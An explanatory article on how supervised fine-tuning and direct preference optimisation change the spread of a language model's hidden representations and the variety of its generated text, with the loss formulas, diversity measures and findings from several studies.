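# How supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation change the diversity of a language model's representations and text

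## What do supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation do to a language model?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large, general collection, and the result is called a base model. Any training after that is called post-training. Two of the most common post-training steps are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to predict example answers to prompts, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers, one better and one worse.

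Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation make a model much more useful, but they also change how varied its representations and text are. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured the vectors of numbers that models compute internally for different texts, and found that these vectors spread over more directions during both steps. Most studies of the text that models write find that it becomes less varied. For example, sixteen answers from a tuned model to one prompt tend to resemble each other more than sixteen from its base model. These findings can both be right, because they concern different quantities.

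### From hidden states to words

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary to come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains:

$$P_\theta(x) = P_\theta(x_1) \times P_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1) \times P_\theta(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) \times \cdots$$

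Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The formula multiplies the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the last token. The model therefore defines a distribution over all possible answers to a prompt, nearly all of which have a probability close to zero.

To get an actual answer, software samples from this distribution. It draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The model first gives each token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the software divides every score by the temperature $\tau$ before turning the scores into probabilities:

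$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

At temperature 1, the probabilities are the ones the model learned. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and 67% and 33% at temperature 2. Many set-ups also use a cut-off called top-p, which keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches $p$.

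Diversity scores from studies that use different sampling settings can't be compared directly. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled at temperature 1. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95 for all their models, although the recommended temperature for their base model is 1. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* lists raising the temperature as one of two ways in which researchers get a model to imitate a population of different people. The other is to put a description of each person in the prompt. But a higher temperature makes all unlikely tokens more probable, whether or not they make sense, and at some point the text becomes incoherent.

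The scores come from the model's hidden states. A model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, the hidden state or representation, for every token, using that token and those before it. At the top of the stack, the model multiplies the last token's vector $h$ by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W h$$

That product is the list of raw scores. As Li and colleagues point out, $h$ determines the whole distribution for the next token, so anything in the prompt can affect that token only by affecting $h$.

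A token scores highly when $h$ points strongly along its row of $W$. If $h$ points along one row much more than along any other, that row's token gets nearly all the probability and repeated sampling keeps returning it. This depends only on the vector for one prompt, and it doesn't determine whether the vectors for different prompts point in similar directions. For example, if a model had one fixed, confident answer to each of a million questions, and every question had a different answer, its hidden states could spread very widely even though its answer to any one question would never vary.

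### The usual order of post-training

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the early pattern in 2022. According to Lambert, its developers first used SFT on roughly ten thousand examples. They then trained a reward model, a second network that learns from people's comparisons to score answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). DPO, introduced in 2023, combines the last two steps into one and requires less computation.

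Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most research on diversity assumes this order. RLVR trains a model on its own attempts at tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and makes the successful attempts more probable. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) kept this order in *Olmo 3* and released the version of the model produced by each stage, which is why research on what each stage does so often uses Olmo models.

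Many developers depart from this recipe. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Meta's Llama 3 went through six rounds of training, each with a new reward model, filtering of sampled answers, SFT and DPO. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2's developers went straight from SFT to RLVR because a program could check the answer to every prompt they had. *Rufus-Air* (2026) replaces DPO with reinforcement learning against a reward model, so that the model learns from its own answers instead of a fixed set of preference pairs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, notes that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning. All of these recipes include SFT, but DPO is common rather than required, so findings about DPO apply only to models trained with it.

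### The SFT loss

A loss is a number that training pushes down. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Supervised fine-tuning uses the probability that the model gives to each token of the example answer, given the text before it. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The total is the negative log-likelihood of the answer, so reducing it makes the answer more probable.

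SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, applied to different data. In practice, according to Lambert, developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to write answers and not questions, and they adjust the model in much smaller steps. For OLMo 2, the peak learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment) fell from 0.0003 in pretraining to 0.00001 in SFT.

### The DPO loss

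Writing good example answers is expensive, and it is often easier to say which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on such judgements directly. Each training item has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The method also needs a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this step, usually the SFT model. From these comes an implicit reward for any answer:

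$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training (the policy, in the jargon of reinforcement learning) gives to the whole answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the reference model. So the reward measures how much more probable the answer has become since DPO began, on a logarithmic scale and multiplied by a constant $\beta$. An answer whose probability hasn't moved has a reward of zero. The loss compares the two rewards:

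$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words: subtract the rejected answer's reward from the preferred answer's, read the result as the chance that the preferred answer would win a comparison, and penalise the model for every bit by which that chance falls short of certainty.

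Some numbers help. At the start both rewards are zero, the chance of winning is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Set $\beta$ to 0.1, and suppose that training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The chance of winning rises only to 0.53 and the loss falls only to 0.63. To bring the chance to 0.9, the ratio between the two probabilities has to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. (This is less wild than it sounds. Over an answer of 200 tokens it comes to about 12% per token.)

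The word "reward" is there because the formula comes out of RLHF. That method maximises a reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution has moved from the reference model's. The best possible model for that goal has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The equation multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the resulting probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ is infeasible in practice because it is a sum over every possible answer. But if one solves the equation for $r$, the term containing $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, leaving the DPO loss.

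A large $\beta$ penalises movement away from the reference model more strongly than a small one. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they wrote that RLHF has this constraint partly to keep answers varied, because without it a model could collapse onto a few answers with high rewards. DPO has the same constraint, but experiments are needed to show how well it preserves variety.

The loss also depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so it can fall while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls more. Lambert reports that this often happens.

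Preference data for DPO can be made without anyone comparing the answers. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took each preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and each rejected answer from a weaker, related model with 0.6 billion. Training with DPO on these pairs teaches the model to resemble the larger model more than the smaller one.

### One prompt, three models

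A base model continues the prompt "write a two-sentence story about a doctor" as if it were the beginning of some document, because pretraining trained it to predict what tends to follow such words in its training text. The continuation may be a story, but it may also be the next item on a teacher's worksheet ("write a three-sentence story about a nurse") or a complaint about the homework. Lambert gives a similar example, in which a base model is given a question about the capital of France and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

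Suppose the SFT data contains this prompt with the answer: "Dr Osei kept every thank-you card in a shoebox. On the night she retired, she answered them all." The loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to "Dr", then to "Osei", then to "kept", and so on. Across many thousands of such examples, the worksheets and complaints lose their probability, which does users no harm. But probability given to an equally good story, such as one about a surgeon called Lindqvist, raises the loss exactly as much as the same probability given to gibberish.

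Suppose someone prefers the shoebox story to "A doctor went to work. She helped many people." The DPO loss falls as the model makes the shoebox story more likely relative to the other one. This can favour any feature that distinguishes the two, such as the named character, the concrete object or the small turn at the end. If judges keep preferring stories of that kind, training keeps reinforcing the same features. Neither the fine-tuning loss nor the DPO loss has a term for how many different stories remain likely, and only the pull towards the reference model limits how far DPO shifts the probabilities.

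### Three things called diversity

Researchers use "diversity" for at least three quantities, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Spread of representations measures how much one model's representations differ across texts. Li and colleagues ran many texts through a model, collected the final hidden state of each, and measured how many directions these vectors effectively vary in. The model doesn't have to generate any text for this.

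From here on, output diversity means how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. Kirk and colleagues measured it by drawing 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, scoring how much the 16 differed, and averaging the scores over the prompts. When most people complain that a chatbot keeps telling the same story, they mean that this kind of diversity is low.

Variety can also be measured more broadly, across prompts or across models. To measure it across prompts, Kirk and colleagues pooled one answer to each of the 500 prompts and scored the pool's variety, which would show whether a model writes the same way whatever the question. To compare models, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended prompts to 25 models from different developers. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means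 that the embeddings point in the same direction.

That last result became well known, but it should be read with caution. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that express different ideas still score above 0.8 for similarity, because both answer the same prompt. Some excess similarity remained under their stricter comparison, and a single image, time as a river, appeared in 80.5% of their 750 metaphors about time. Still, they concluded that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind. The original study also compared finished models, so it couldn't show which step of training made them alike.

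### Why the variety matters

People who use a model for creative work want options, and 58% of the 26,070 open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues collected from real chats asked for creative content. A common tactic for hard problems in mathematics or code is to sample many attempts and keep one that passes a check, which helps little if every attempt makes the same mistake. A model that always gives one view on contested moral and political questions can make a real disagreement look settled. But Karouzos and colleagues note that part of the lost variety consists of wrong answers, which the training was meant to remove.

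## How are the spread of representations and the variety of text measured?

Many measures of diversity are effective numbers, which are counts in which rare items add less than one. Take a bag of 100 marbles, with 90 red, 5 blue and 5 green. It holds three colours, but someone who draws from it will nearly always get red, so "three" overstates the variety. The usual correction takes the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

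$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of colour $i$. Three equal shares give 3, and shares of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give 1.48. Researchers apply this formula both to a model's hidden states and to its answers, and the two results can differ completely.

### The spread of representations

The calculation needs a large set of texts. Li and colleagues run each text through the model and keep one vector for it, the last layer's hidden state for the last token. After subtracting the average vector from each of these, they stack them in a matrix $F$, with one row for each of the $M$ texts and one column for each of the $d$ numbers in a vector. The covariance matrix is then

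$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{M} F^{\top} F$$

Its eigenvectors are directions at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue $\sigma_i$ is the variance of the vectors along one of them. Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives the variance shares $p_i$. The effective number of these shares is the effective rank, also called RankMe:

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

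The result is 1 if all the variance lies along a single direction, and $d$ if the vectors vary equally in every direction.

Li and colleagues also sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and fit a curve to them. In language models, the eigenvalues fall off roughly as a power law, $\sigma_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. If the decay exponent $\alpha$ is 1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and if it is 2, the tenth is a hundredth of the first. A large exponent therefore corresponds to a low effective rank. The exponent doesn't depend on $d$, which helps when comparing models whose vectors have different lengths.

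The participation ratio is another effective number, with squares in place of the entropy:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \sigma_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Squaring makes small shares negligible, so this measure depends more on the few largest directions than effective rank does. For shares of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, this measure is 1.23 and the effective rank is 1.48.

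Li and colleagues found some evidence that the small directions matter. They tested models on SciQ, a set of science questions with four options each, after removing parts of the models' representations. OLMo-2 7B answered 97.0% of the questions correctly with its representations intact. Its accuracy fell to 15.5% when they kept only the ten largest directions, below the 25% expected from guessing, but was still 96.6% when they removed only those ten. A measure that mostly reflects the largest directions can therefore miss changes in smaller ones that the model needs to answer correctly.

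Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models, such as a base model and its fine-tuned version. Both models process the same $M$ texts, which gives two centred matrices $X$ and $Y$. The common linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top} Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \; \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value runs from 0 to 1. It is high when texts that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other, and rotating or uniformly enlarging either set of vectors doesn't change it. CKA can't show which of the two models has the wider spread. It also depends heavily on the largest directions: if one model has variance shares of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the other is a copy that has lost the two smaller directions entirely, their CKA is still 0.997.

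### The variety of answers

For output diversity, Karouzos and colleagues score 16 answers to each prompt and then average over prompts.

The simplest scores count words. An n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens, and a set of answers with many different n-grams has high lexical diversity. Long answers repeat themselves more, so a plain ratio of different n-grams to all n-grams penalises length. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) divides by the number of different n-grams that chance would produce:

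$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

$T$ is the total number of n-grams in the whole set of answers, $U$ is the number of different n-grams, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. If 1,000 n-grams were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, about 995 would be different, so a set with 400 different n-grams has a score of 400/995, or about 0.40. Karouzos and colleagues average the score over n-grams of one to five tokens. The correction assumes that every item in the vocabulary is equally likely, which is far from true of real language, so it only partly removes the effect of length.

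To measure semantic diversity, researchers turn each answer into a vector with a separate embedding model, trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. These vectors, $e_1, \dots, e_K$ for $K$ answers, are different from the hidden states of the model under study. The mean pairwise embedding distance is

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

A value of 0 means that all the vectors point the same way. Lexical and semantic scores can move in opposite directions. On prompts for short stories, the EAD of Olmo 3's reasoning version was 0.80, up from 0.23 in the base model, while the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The tuned model used more varied wording for more similar stories. (Part of the rise in EAD may come from repetition inside single answers. A base model that gets stuck repeating a phrase will score low, however much its answers differ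 from each other.)

The Vendi score applies the effective-number formula to the same embeddings. It puts the cosine similarity of every pair of answers into a $K \times K$ table, divides the table by $K$, and takes its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The Vendi score is 1 for sixteen identical answers and 16 for sixteen completely dissimilar ones. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, and a score of 1.38. The score is easier to interpret than an average distance, but as Karouzos and colleagues point out, both are calculated from the same similarities. Agreement between them is therefore not independent confirmation.

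Two answers can also be about the same thing and contradict each other. Natural language inference (NLI) classifiers take two sentences and estimate the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from that of entailment and average the result over both orders of the pair. The score is 1 minus the mean over all pairs. A score near 0 means that the answers entail each other, 1 is neutral, and a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh entailments. Because the classifier was built for single sentences, Karouzos and colleagues compare each sentence of one answer with the sentence in the same position in the other. Two answers that make the same points in a different order can therefore look unrelated.

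On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, the reasoning model had an embedding distance of 0.09, compared with 0.41 for the base model. Their contradiction scores were close, at 1.04 and 1.09 respectively. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining contradictions reflect a real range of views or incoherence.

NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, counts distinct answers. A classifier trained on people's judgements decides whether two answers are equivalent in practice. Equivalent answers are grouped together, so a reworded joke doesn't count as a second joke, and the score is the number of groups among $k$ samples. The score depends on how different two answers must be for the classifier to treat them as distinct, and it can't exceed $k$.

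All of these scores require finished text. The branching factor uses the model's own probabilities instead. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define it as

$$B = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N} H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\Big)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over answers to the prompt $x$, and $N$ is the length of an answer in tokens. It is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at an average step. If $B$ is 2 and answers have ten tokens, there are effectively $2^{10}$, or 1,024, answers.

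Summing over all possible answers is infeasible, so Yang and colleagues estimate the branching factor from 50 sampled answers. For short answers, they compute the entropy at every step. For long ones, they use the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens. As the answer gets longer, this average approaches the value that the entropy calculation would give. The method needs no embedding model, but it requires access to the language model's probabilities, and a choice between two synonyms raises the branching factor just as a choice between two ideas does.

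For problems with checkable answers, many researchers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Drawing exactly $k$ answers gives a noisy estimate, so they draw a larger number $N$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $N$ include no correct one. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@5 is 0.78. Li and colleagues draw 512 answers per problem and take $k$ up to 256. A model can score well because it is accurate, because it tries many approaches, or both, so pass@k alone doesn't measure variety.

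### One formula, opposite rankings

The measures can diverge widely, as in these two hypothetical models. Across a large set of texts, 90% of the variance in Model A's hidden states lies along one direction and 5% along each of two others, yet the model has three completely different, equally likely answers to any one prompt. Model B's hidden states vary equally in three directions, but it gives one answer to each prompt 90% of the time and two others 5% of the time each.

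| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of the hidden states | 1.48 | 3 |
| Participation ratio of the hidden states | 1.23 | 3 |
| Effective number of answers to one prompt | 3 | 1.48 |
| Mean distance between two answers to one prompt | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Distinct answers expected in 10 samples | 2.95 | 1.80 |

The same formula gives 1.48 and 3, but for hidden states it compares different texts, with one vector each, while for answers it compares repeated attempts at a single text. Model B is a milder version of the earlier model that has one fixed answer to each of a million questions. So a rise in effective rank during fine-tuning is no evidence that a user who asks the same question ten times will get more varied answers.

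Pass@10 also depends on which answer is correct. Model B scores practically 1, slightly above Model A's 0.98, if the correct answer is the one it gives 90% of the time, but only 0.40 if the correct answer is one of its rare ones.

The branching factor ranks the models correctly here, but its value depends on the length of the answers. Model A's branching factor is 1.12 if its three answers have 10 tokens each, but 1.01 if they have 100 tokens each.

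### How the set-up changes the result

Effective rank depends on the model, the layer, the token position and the set of texts. If it is calculated from the last token's hidden state, texts about different subjects may be close together because the same word is likely to follow them. The number of texts also limits the effective rank, since $M$ texts can't vary in more than $M-1$ directions. Li and colleagues say the calculation needs about 10,000 samples, and they used 15,000 passages of web text, each at most 512 tokens long, for their measurements of pretraining.

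They also repeated those measurements with other layers, numbers of texts, text lengths and datasets, and the pattern over pretraining stayed the same. However, these checks cover only pretraining. Fine-tuning particularly changes how a model responds to chat prompts, so the spread of its representations may change differently over chats than over web passages.

Researchers also calculate effective rank in different ways. Some compute the shares from the singular values of the matrix of vectors, which are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. For the same vectors, this raises Model A's effective rank from 1.48 to 2.34, so comparing published values requires first checking which version each one uses.

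Sampling settings affect the measured diversity of text, by an amount that depends on the measure. Karouzos and colleagues used the same settings for every model and checked how much these changed the base model's scores. Compared with the base model's recommended settings (temperature 1 and top-p 0.7), the shared settings lowered EAD by 18% on average, embedding distance by 11% and the contradiction score by 3%. These changes are small compared with the loss of semantic diversity after fine-tuning in the same study, so temperature doesn't explain that loss.

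They also checked answer length. Averaged over their models, answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had 137 words and an embedding distance of 0.13, while answers to TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, had 142 words and a distance of 0.26. So length doesn't explain why some tasks have more varied answers than others. It could still affect comparisons between tuned and base models, which often write answers of different lengths for the same task. Yang and colleagues make a related objection to n-gram measures, which they consider confounded by both output length and vocabulary size.

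### Does a higher effective rank mean a better model?

*RankMe* (2022), which gave the measure its name, proposed effective rank as a way to choose between models trained without labels. In its experiments, the effective rank on the training dataset predicted how useful the representations would be on other datasets. The measure was attractive because computing it required no labelled data or further training.

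The evidence from language models is much less clear. Li and colleagues found that, during pretraining, accuracy on SciQ was higher when effective rank was lower, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.89 for six models. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a higher rank meant better performance, but it doesn't show that a low rank helps, because both quantities change as training goes on.

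Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested the link more directly in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They pretrained 108 small models, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, and varied the training settings one at a time. They mainly measured $W$, the matrix that turns a hidden state into a score for each token. In the best models, $W$ often had a high effective rank, but there were many exceptions. Among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss, the effective rank of $W$ ranged from about 40% to 80% of its maximum.

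Training settings explained the rank better. Larger batches, which use more text for each parameter update, consistently raised the rank, but the loss was lowest at an intermediate batch size. Stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, also raised the rank, but the smallest models performed best with weak decay. The rank of $W$ also did not reliably predict how well a model learned from later fine-tuning on Python code. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing such measures only between models with matched training settings, and using them alongside tests of what the models can do.

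Their results don't apply directly to Li and colleagues' measurements, which use hidden states. In the small models, the effective rank of the hidden states was higher than that of $W$, varied much less, and didn't explain differences in performance either. The results are still relevant to post-training because SFT and DPO differ from pretraining in their training settings as well as their data, and any of these differences could contribute to a change in effective rank.

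### Alike in meaning, different in form

Embedding distance is the most common measure of output diversity, so it matters what embeddings leave out. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked people to rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning and in form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised this to 0.61. The correlation with form was only 0.14, too weak to distinguish from chance, whereas simply checking whether both answers used lists reached 0.59. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but people gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form. (The researchers had edited some of the pairs to vary their form while keeping the meaning, which may exaggerate the gap.)

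Form mattered to people's overall judgement too, although less than meaning did. Qiu and colleagues therefore used 25 metrics in five groups: meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. For each one they computed the distance between two answers from the same model, $D_{\text{intra}}$, and between answers from different models to the same prompt, $D_{\text{inter}}$. They then placed the second on a scale set by the first and by random pairs of answers:

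$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

An $N$ of 1 means that outputs from two different models are as alike as two samples from one model, and an $N$ of 0 means that they are no more alike than random pairs. Across 18 models, $N$ was 0.91 for embedding similarity, the highest of all 25 metrics, but 0.34 for BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, so the models gave similar content in noticeably different words. $N$ was 0.10 for how answers end.

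Qiu and colleagues compared releases from 2024 to 2026 in five model families and found that models mostly became more repetitive while growing further apart from each other. Distances within a model, which correspond to output diversity, fell on 17 of the 22 metrics that changed significantly. Distances between models rose on 14 of the 21 that changed significantly. The embedding distance between models fell by 10.0%, but the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%. The releases also differ in size and architecture, so these trends can't be attributed to post-training alone.

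A comparison of Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 comes closer to isolating the training steps. The embedding distance between the two models fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO. Many of their differences in form appeared during SFT, and later training changed them unevenly. By the end of RLVR, the models differed more in their headings, openings and closings, but less in how heavily they used lists. Whether the models appear to become more alike after SFT therefore depends on whether one measures embeddings or headings.

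## Do the model's internal representations spread out or contract?

Most of the evidence that representations spread out during fine-tuning comes from one model, Tülu 3.1 8B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by applying SFT, DPO and RLVR to Meta's base model Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues reran the SFT and DPO stages with the published settings so that they could examine the model partway through each stage. They found that the effective rank of the last layer's hidden states rose steadily during SFT and DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR.

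The paper shows these trajectories only as a graph, without exact values, and calls its findings "primarily correlational". DPO came after SFT in this chain and used different data and a different learning rate, any of which could explain the rise in rank during DPO. A useful control would be to run DPO on the same pairs with the preferred answer in each pair chosen at random. If the rank rose just as much, the preferences wouldn't be the cause.

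Other researchers have measured other models and found almost no change in rank, or a fall.

### What "entropy-seeking" means

Li and colleagues call SFT and DPO "entropy-seeking" and RLVR "compression-seeking". The terms come from their study of pretraining in OLMo models and EleutherAI's Pythia models. At the very start of pretraining, the representations collapse onto a few directions and the model mostly repeats itself. In the entropy-seeking phase that follows, the effective rank grows two- to threefold. It then falls in the compression-seeking phase, as the variance concentrates in the dominant directions.

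Entropy here is calculated from the variance shares in the RankMe formula. It doesn't measure how random the model's answers are, so an entropy-seeking stage can make the text more predictable.

Models also learn different things in each phase. Li and colleagues compared the Pythia models with a program that predicts the next token by finding the longest run of preceding tokens that also appears in the training data. The models' probabilities agreed most with the program's near the end of the expansion. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual quiz questions, rose mostly during the contraction. Li and colleagues concluded that models learn short phrases while the rank rises and learn to use longer contexts while it falls.

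They carry this idea over to fine-tuning. SFT, they suggest, teaches the model each example almost separately, so that learning one answer has little effect on the others, and the representations expand to hold all these separate lessons. (They tested the idea by measuring the loss on data unlike the fine-tuning data.)

It's hard to predict the effect of SFT from pretraining, though. Both use the same loss, and under that loss the rank rose and then fell. Li and colleagues explain this rise and fall with a very small linear model that learns to sort inputs into classes, which stand for tokens. The model separates the common classes first, and the rank rises. By the time it separates the rare ones, it has no spare dimensions. Directions that are already large grow fastest, so the new information goes mostly into those, and the rank falls. When Li and colleagues made all the classes equally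 common, or gave the model about as many dimensions as classes, the rank only rose.

The SFT loss can raise or lower the rank, depending on the data and how far training has gone. The rise in Tülu may be typical, but the form of the loss doesn't guarantee it.

### Does the DPO loss push representations apart?

For DPO, Li and colleagues give a more specific reason, which is that its loss is contrastive. Contrastive learning trains a network to pick out a matching item from others that don't match. In SimCLR, a contrastive method for images, the match is an altered copy of the same picture and the other items are different pictures. Earlier research found that the rank of the representations tends to rise during this kind of training, as the network learns more features that distinguish one picture from another.

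The DPO loss for one pair of answers has the same form:

$$-\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) = -\log \frac{e^{\hat r_w}}{e^{\hat r_w} + e^{\hat r_l}}$$

Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answer serves as the match, and the rejected answer serves as the only non-match, called a negative example.

The algebra is correct, but the two losses compare different things. SimCLR compares representations directly, so its loss falls when the vectors for different pictures move apart. DPO compares how much the probabilities of two answers to the same prompt have changed. Its loss doesn't include the distance between the hidden states of different prompts, which RankMe depends on. Suppose the preferred answer in every pair is the more polite one. The model could reduce the loss by moving all its hidden states the same way, towards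 polite wording, and the effective rank wouldn't change.

Common versions of RLVR are also contrastive, since they raise the probability of successful attempts and lower that of failed ones, yet the rank fell during RLVR. DPO's contrastive form may contribute to the rise in rank, but it can't be the whole explanation.

### How much do the weights change?

One way to judge the size of the change is to compare the model's weights, another name for its parameters, before and after training. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, did this for 12 post-training chains from eight model families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. DPO changed the weights much less than SFT did:

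| Base model | Change in the weights from SFT | Further change from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.3% | 0.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.6% | 0.03% |

(The percentages give the size of the change relative to the size of the weights before that step. They don't measure how much the model's behaviour changed.)

A weight matrix turns one vector into another. It stretches its input by a different factor along each of a set of directions, and these factors are its singular values. Qi and colleagues wrote each matrix $W$ as

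$$W = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

where $V$ holds the input directions, $\Sigma$ the singular values and $U$ the output directions. They then listed the singular values before and after each training step. The cosine similarity between the two lists was above 0.9999 in every case.

The largest singular values dominate that similarity, so Qi and colleagues also measured the biggest change in any one singular value, as a percentage of the largest singular value. This change averaged at most 0.03% across a model's matrices for DPO, and 8.6% for the most heavily fine-tuned SFT model. The stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest) changed by about 3% at most.

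The rank of the hidden states could still have changed a lot, because the spread of a matrix's outputs also depends on which inputs it stretches. Take a matrix with singular values of 10 and 1, and inputs whose variance is 1 along one direction and 100 along another. If the matrix stretches the low-variance direction by 10, both output variances are 100, and the effective rank is 2. If training turns the matrix so that it stretches the high-variance direction by 10 instead, without changing its singular values, the output variances are 10,000 and 1, and the effective rank is 1.001.

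Qi and colleagues found changes of this sort. They split each weight change into three parts: one that changes the stretch along the original directions, one that mixes those directions, and one that lies outside them. They then rebuilt the tuned models without the change in stretch and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. In 24 of the 25 cases where post-training had improved the score, the rebuilt model came within 4.3 points of the fully tuned one.

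The exception was a model with 1.5 billion parameters that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the answers of its much larger model R1. Removing the change in stretch lowered its score from 49.2 to 28.9. The model then used the word "Wait" an average of 172 times per answer, up from 46, and often didn't reach a conclusion. Removing a random change of the same size lowered the score by only 5 points, so the size of the change in stretch alone doesn't explain the larger drop.

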